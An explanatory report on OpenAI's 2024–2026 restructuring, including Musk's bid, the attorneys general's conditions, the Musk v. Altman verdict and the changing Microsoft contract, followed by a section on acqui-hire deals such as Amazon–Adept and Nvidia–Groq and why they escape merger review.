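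Opponents thought the plan abandoned the reason for having a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that the founders chose a nonprofit so that OpenAI would have an enforceable duty to favor the public over investors. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accuses the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

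People also argued about how much the nonprofit should receive, because a charity that gives up something valuable has to get fair value for it. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* says the nonprofit was reportedly in line for at least a quarter of the new company in October 2024, a stake then worth $37.5 billion, but by late January the reported figure had fallen to about $30 billion. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Markup (2025) that control alone was worth at least $30 billion. Buyers usually pay extra for a stake that lets them run a company, and Weissman wanted the nonprofit to receive that premium on top of its share of the profits.

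On February 10, 2025, a group led by Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, more than either figure. The group included his AI company, xAI, the investment firm Vy Capital and the Hollywood executive Ari Emanuel, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025). Altman replied on X by offering to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion.

The bid is only a rough measure of what control was worth, because it also covered the nonprofit's right to all profits above the investors' ceilings. In addition, Musk ran a competitor and was suing to stop the restructuring. His lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI halted its conversion, according to Fortune (2025), which suggests that he cared at least as much about blocking the plan as about buying the assets.

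Still, OpenAI could not ignore the size of Musk's offer. It wanted to buy out the nonprofit's control for about a third of that amount. A legal expert told Fortune (2025) that the board had to consider an outside bid and, if it accepted less, explain why the assets were worth less or why its own plan was better.

The board rejected the bid four days later. Fortune (2025) explained that a nonprofit's directors can turn down the highest bidder because they answer to its mission, whereas directors selling an ordinary company generally have to seek the best price for shareholders. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the offer was "not in the best interests of OAI's mission". Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, replied that the directors had a duty to consider it in good faith and had rejected it before they said they had received it.

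OpenAI's directors could easily defend refusing Musk's $97.4 billion bid, but that defense made their own plan harder to justify. If the mission was a reason not to sell him control, they needed to explain why it allowed them to give control to other investors for less. OpenAI pointed out in court that Musk had a similar problem, because he was offering to buy the charity's assets while arguing that nobody could transfer them for private gain.

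### The May 2025 reversal

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had been reviewing the plan since October 2024, and her office says OpenAI changed it after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

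The reversal hurt investors less than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI still planned to remove the caps on their returns. DealBook reported in *The Stakes for OpenAI's Plan B* that backers had invested nearly $64 billion and that some said privately that little had changed. Altman argued that the new plan also satisfied SoftBank, which could otherwise have withheld $10 billion. A lawyer for Musk called the plan "a transparent dodge".

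The DealBook item is the best available example of how the newsletter covered safety in this story. Its opening sentence lists AI safety first among the stakes, ahead of investors' profits and the fight with Musk. The item then devotes several paragraphs to investors, SoftBank and Microsoft, and returns to safety in one sentence about experts who feared that a profit-minded OpenAI would neglect it. It does not explain how a nonprofit board would prevent that. The item is mostly about who gets what and who still has to agree. The Times's report on Musk's bid has a similar emphasis and describes a personal feud that complicated OpenAI's fund-raising.

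### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings and Bonta agreed in October 2025 not to object to the restructuring, in return for commitments from OpenAI. Several of these deal directly with safety, unlike any of the financing terms that have become public. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set them out:

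- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. Within a year a second Foundation director must also serve only on the Foundation's board.
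- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of the state.

The second condition addresses an objection to the May plan. Not For Private Gain had pointed out that the old company's operating agreement placed the mission above any obligation to make a profit, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors would ordinarily balance the two. The condition restores the old priority only for safety and security, so its effect depends largely on how OpenAI classifies a decision. For example, when to release a model could be a safety question or a commercial one.

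The California memorandum also leaves the Foundation's board free to give up control by relinquishing the special class of shares that gives the Foundation its power. Bonta would get advance notice and could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but the memorandum does not give him a veto. To stop the board, he would have to persuade the directors or go to court.

When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says this overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Its clearest attempt to do so was the dismissal of Altman, who was reinstated within a week.

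The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports a related criticism from people who remember California's health insurers becoming for-profit companies in the 1990s. Those conversions produced foundations, such as the California Endowment, that had separate boards and no part in running the insurers. A separate foundation would be more independent of OpenAI but would have less power over what OpenAI builds. The attorneys general accepted overlapping boards so that the foundation would keep that power.

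Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The group organized against the plan, so its praise is good evidence that the attorneys general obtained meaningful concessions.

### What each party received

The new company issued ordinary shares, whose value rises with no ceiling. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stakes at closing, and Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) values Microsoft's:

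| Holder | Stake | Value, October 2025 | Appoints directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | All of them |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion | None |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | about $235 billion | None |

The Foundation therefore ended up with shares worth a third more than Musk's bid and kept control. Most of the difference came from OpenAI's rising valuation. At the $300 billion valuation SoftBank had agreed to in March 2025, a 26 percent stake would have been worth $78 billion.

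The Foundation gave up its claim on everything above the investors' ceilings. Suppose, hypothetically, that those ceilings added up to $1 trillion. Under the old terms, the Foundation would have received nothing from the first trillion dollars OpenAI paid out and everything after that. Under the new terms, it receives 26 percent from the start. A total payout of $500 billion would give the Foundation $130 billion instead of nothing, while a payout of $10 trillion would give it $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. In this example, the new terms are better for the Foundation up to a total payout of about $1.35 trillion and worse beyond it.

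Critics care most about the very large outcomes, because OpenAI's founders designed the ceilings for them. Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, discusses a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have received less than one percent of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. A 26 percent stake would be worth about $8 trillion. The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This would recover some of the difference, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to show how much.

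A scenario of that size is speculative, and a charity might reasonably prefer $130 billion in shares to a claim that could turn out to be worthless. But besides raising money for charity, the ceilings were meant to keep investors from gaining from OpenAI's growth beyond a certain point. Now there is no limit on what any shareholder, including the Foundation, can gain from that growth.

### Musk v. Altman

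Musk's lawsuit was the main chance for a court to decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of a breach of charitable trust, that is, of abandoning the purpose donors had funded and then profiting from it. Both men denied it.

The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026 and lasted three weeks. On May 18 the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. By law, he had three years to sue. The jury decided he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), which cites The Times. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers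 adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims.

The verdict removed a serious legal threat to OpenAI, but Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal. Unless his appeal succeeds, the job of holding the Foundation to its mission falls mainly to the attorneys general. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

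## Partnerships and hiring deals that stop short of a merger

A large company can get an AI developer's technology without buying the developer. It can license the technology, hire the people who built it, or invest in exchange for a share of the revenue. The developer stays legally independent, so the deal may fall outside the rules that make companies report large mergers to the government in advance. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is the most valuable such deal, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have made smaller ones.

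No known article under Hirsch's name covers these deals. The AI deal closest to her confirmed work, SpaceX's purchase of xAI, was an ordinary acquisition of a whole company.

### What Microsoft received for $13 billion

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came with a contract. When Microsoft (2025) listed the main terms in January 2025, the contract was due to run through 2030. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, such as the Copilot assistant. Its cloud business, Azure, had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the models. The two companies also paid each other a share of certain revenue, with OpenAI reportedly paying 20 percent of its sales.

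Microsoft also earned money by renting computers to OpenAI. Prior (2026) reports in Foreign Policy Journal that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $13 billion at the start of that year and $24 billion by March, so Microsoft was recording about as much from OpenAI as OpenAI was earning from all its customers. A 20 percent revenue share would account for perhaps $4 billion of the $24.1 billion, and most of the rest probably came from cloud computing.

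Microsoft does not disclose how much of that $24.1 billion in revenue is profit. OpenAI still owed $6 billion of the revenue at the end of June, about three months of business.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in 2019, OpenAI said it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under an unusual clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The clause suited the nonprofit's mission because investors could profit from the products OpenAI made along the way, but not from the technology the nonprofit existed to look after.

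Deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI was difficult because its charter defines the term loosely, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The nonprofit's board was supposed to decide, so OpenAI could in principle cut off its largest investor by declaring that it had reached AGI.

A 2023 agreement gave Microsoft some protection by defining AGI in financial terms. According to documents The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. A system that could do most human jobs might still fail this test if competition kept prices low. The test also weakened the clause as a safeguard, because Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could earn enough to pay those investors in full. It still required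 judgment, because the systems had only to be capable of earning the $100 billion, not to have earned it already.

### How the contract changed

The companies revised the contract three times between January 2025 and April 2026, and each revision made them less dependent on each other.

| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing for OpenAI | Microsoft has right of first refusal | No right of first refusal, but OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
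| Where OpenAI sells its API | Azure only | Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud, usually Azure first |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2030, unless OpenAI reaches AGI first | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Through 2030 | Until experts verify AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |

Before January 2025, OpenAI had to get its computing from Microsoft. Microsoft then had only a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft turned down the business. GeekWire noted that this change cleared the way for the Stargate data centers.

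OpenAI then needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring before SoftBank's deadline at the end of 2025. In September the two companies announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding without giving its terms (Microsoft, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations* took this to mean they had not settled their main disagreements, including the AGI clause. By then OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, so it needed to raise far more money than its old structure was likely to attract.

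The binding agreement followed in October. Microsoft (2025) explained that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own. Microsoft would also lose much less if AGI were declared. It would keep its rights to the models and products, including those developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement does not define. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so, it had to stay within limits on computing power, though these were far above what developers then used to train leading models.

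Amazon's investment strained the remaining exclusivity. Under the deal, announced in February 2026, OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's AI chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

Two months later Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. In return, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue and secured OpenAI's payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. They are almost certainly right about the revenue share and the license to models and products. The April announcement does not mention the research methods, so the panel may still have a role there.

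The change gave both companies more certainty, but the nonprofit lost some of its power. Its board could once have cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from OpenAI's most advanced technology by declaring the technology AGI. The board can still stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but Microsoft's license now lasts until 2032 however capable the models become.

### How an acqui-hire works

In an acqui-hire, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and most valuable staff and pays a fee to license its technology. The start-up uses some or all of the fee to repay investors, and the remaining staff carry on under a new chief executive. Journalists often call these deals "reverse acqui-hires" because in an older kind of acqui-hire the buyer bought the start-up itself, mainly to get its staff.

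Amazon's deal with Adept in June 2024 was one of the first such deals. Adept was a two-year-old start-up whose AI agents operated ordinary business software. A recruiter, for instance, could have an agent find candidates on LinkedIn and copy their profiles into a Salesforce database. The company had raised about $415 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. But it needed to raise more money to keep building its own models, and it explored a sale to several companies, including Meta, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*.

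Microsoft, which had already invested in Adept, nearly made a deal first. Two sources told Fortune (2024) that Adept had signed a term sheet (an outline of a deal's main terms) from Microsoft for something other than a standard acquisition. A Microsoft spokesman said the company had "zero intent to purchase the company in whole or in part". Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can license a start-up's technology and hire its staff without purchasing any part of it.

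Ten days after that report, Adept announced that its chief executive, David Luan, and several other founders and employees were leaving for Amazon. Luan later ran Amazon's AGI Lab. Amazon took a non-exclusive license to Adept's models, datasets and other technology, so Adept could also license them to others. AWSInsider (2024) reports that about 20 employees stayed at Adept under Zach Brock, the former head of engineering. Adept stopped building its own models and focused on agents.

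Amazon declined to disclose the terms, according to ThePrint (2024), but The Times put the license fee at $330 million or more, a minimum of about 80 percent of what Adept had raised. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer pays the shareholders directly. Here the fee went to Adept, which had to decide how much to pay out and how much to keep for the remaining business. That split is not public, so Adept's investors may have made a small profit or lost part of their investment.

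### Inflection, Character.AI, Scale AI and Groq

In March 2024 Microsoft hired more than 70 employees of Inflection, the developer of a chatbot called Pi, and paid a reported $650 million, mostly for a license. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* cites a source who said that some investors, including Greylock and Dragoneer, would get back 1.5 times their money. At that rate $650 million could repay only about $433 million of investment, and Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 alone. So other investors must have received less, or Inflection must have had other money to pay them.

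Inflection survived, turned to customized models for businesses, and bought two small start-ups in November 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI acquires automation startups BoostKPI and Jelled.ai* (2024).

In August 2024 Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left the company to found the chatbot maker Character.AI. Google reportedly paid close to $3 billion for a license, and most of the money went to buying out the start-up's shareholders.

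In 2025, Meta paid about $15 billion for a 49 percent nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Several Scale customers that competed with Meta cut back their business with Scale afterward.

Nvidia went much further in December 2025, when it agreed to pay about $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. It also hired Groq's founder and other leaders. The price was about three times Groq's $6.9 billion valuation from a few months earlier, Ma, Kruppa and colleagues reported in The Information, though it may have included later payments that depended on the new employees' performance. CNBC reported the deal as an acquisition. Groq said it would remain independent under a new chief executive and keep running its cloud business, according to DealStreetAsia's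 *Nvidia seals tech licensing deal with AI startup Groq, hires key execs*.

### What companies have to report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing a large purchase of shares or assets. The threshold was $119.5 million in 2024. The companies must then usually wait 30 days, and the agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents.

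Amazon's payment to Adept was well over the reporting threshold, but the law applies only to acquisitions. Hiring people is not an acquisition of assets, and neither, generally, is a non-exclusive license, because the start-up still owns the technology and can license it again. Purchases of non-voting shares, like Meta's stake in Scale, are also exempt. OpenAI's capped-profit arm was a limited liability company. An investor in that kind of company generally has to notify the agencies only if the deal gives it a right to at least half of the profits, or at least half of the assets if the company shuts down. Microsoft's reported share of the profits was 49 percent.

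Antitrust laws still apply to a deal that companies don't have to report, and the agencies can sue to undo it. But the agencies may first learn of it from a newspaper or a company's blog, after the staff have moved.

The FTC looked into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and asked Amazon about Adept. In January 2024 it had also ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights, and that the AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers and for developers to change suppliers, and could give the cloud companies confidential information about the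 technology. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was more willing to treat a hiring deal as a merger. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft had in effect acquired part of Inflection's business, because the team had brought its know-how with it. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. In March 2025 it decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

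Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the U.S. FTC, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the agency was starting to examine whether companies used acqui-hires to avoid review. DealStreetAsia had noted a few weeks earlier that regulators had not undone any of these deals.

### Whether the deals harm competition

John Coyle, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, told O'Brien and Parvini that Amazon was clearly trying to avoid antitrust problems when it hired Adept's staff without buying the company. He called it "a straight up poach". Critics object that such a deal can remove a competitor as effectively as a merger, without requiring a review beforehand. Corrigan, Luong and Schoeberl (2024) argue in *Acquiring AI Companies* that policymakers should monitor acquisitions because competition affects the speed and direction of AI development. Such monitoring is harder when a deal doesn't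 count as an acquisition.

The companies and their supporters reply that many start-ups cannot afford to compete in building models. A license fee returns money to investors, who can put it into new start-ups, and engineers are free to change jobs. In *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire*, Ha (2025) reports that Luan called it "perfectly rational" for companies like Amazon to make such deals.

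This defense works fairly well for Adept, which was short of money and already looking for a buyer. Blocking the deal might only have led to a different sale or a slower failure. The defense is much weaker for Groq, which had recently raised money and was trying to take business from Nvidia, the company that hired its leaders. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon wrote that the non-exclusive license "may keep the fiction of competition alive".

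Delay also matters more in these deals than in an ordinary merger. A court can make a company sell a business it has bought, but it cannot make engineers return to their former employer. By the time regulators finish investigating, the start-up may have nobody left who could rebuild its work.
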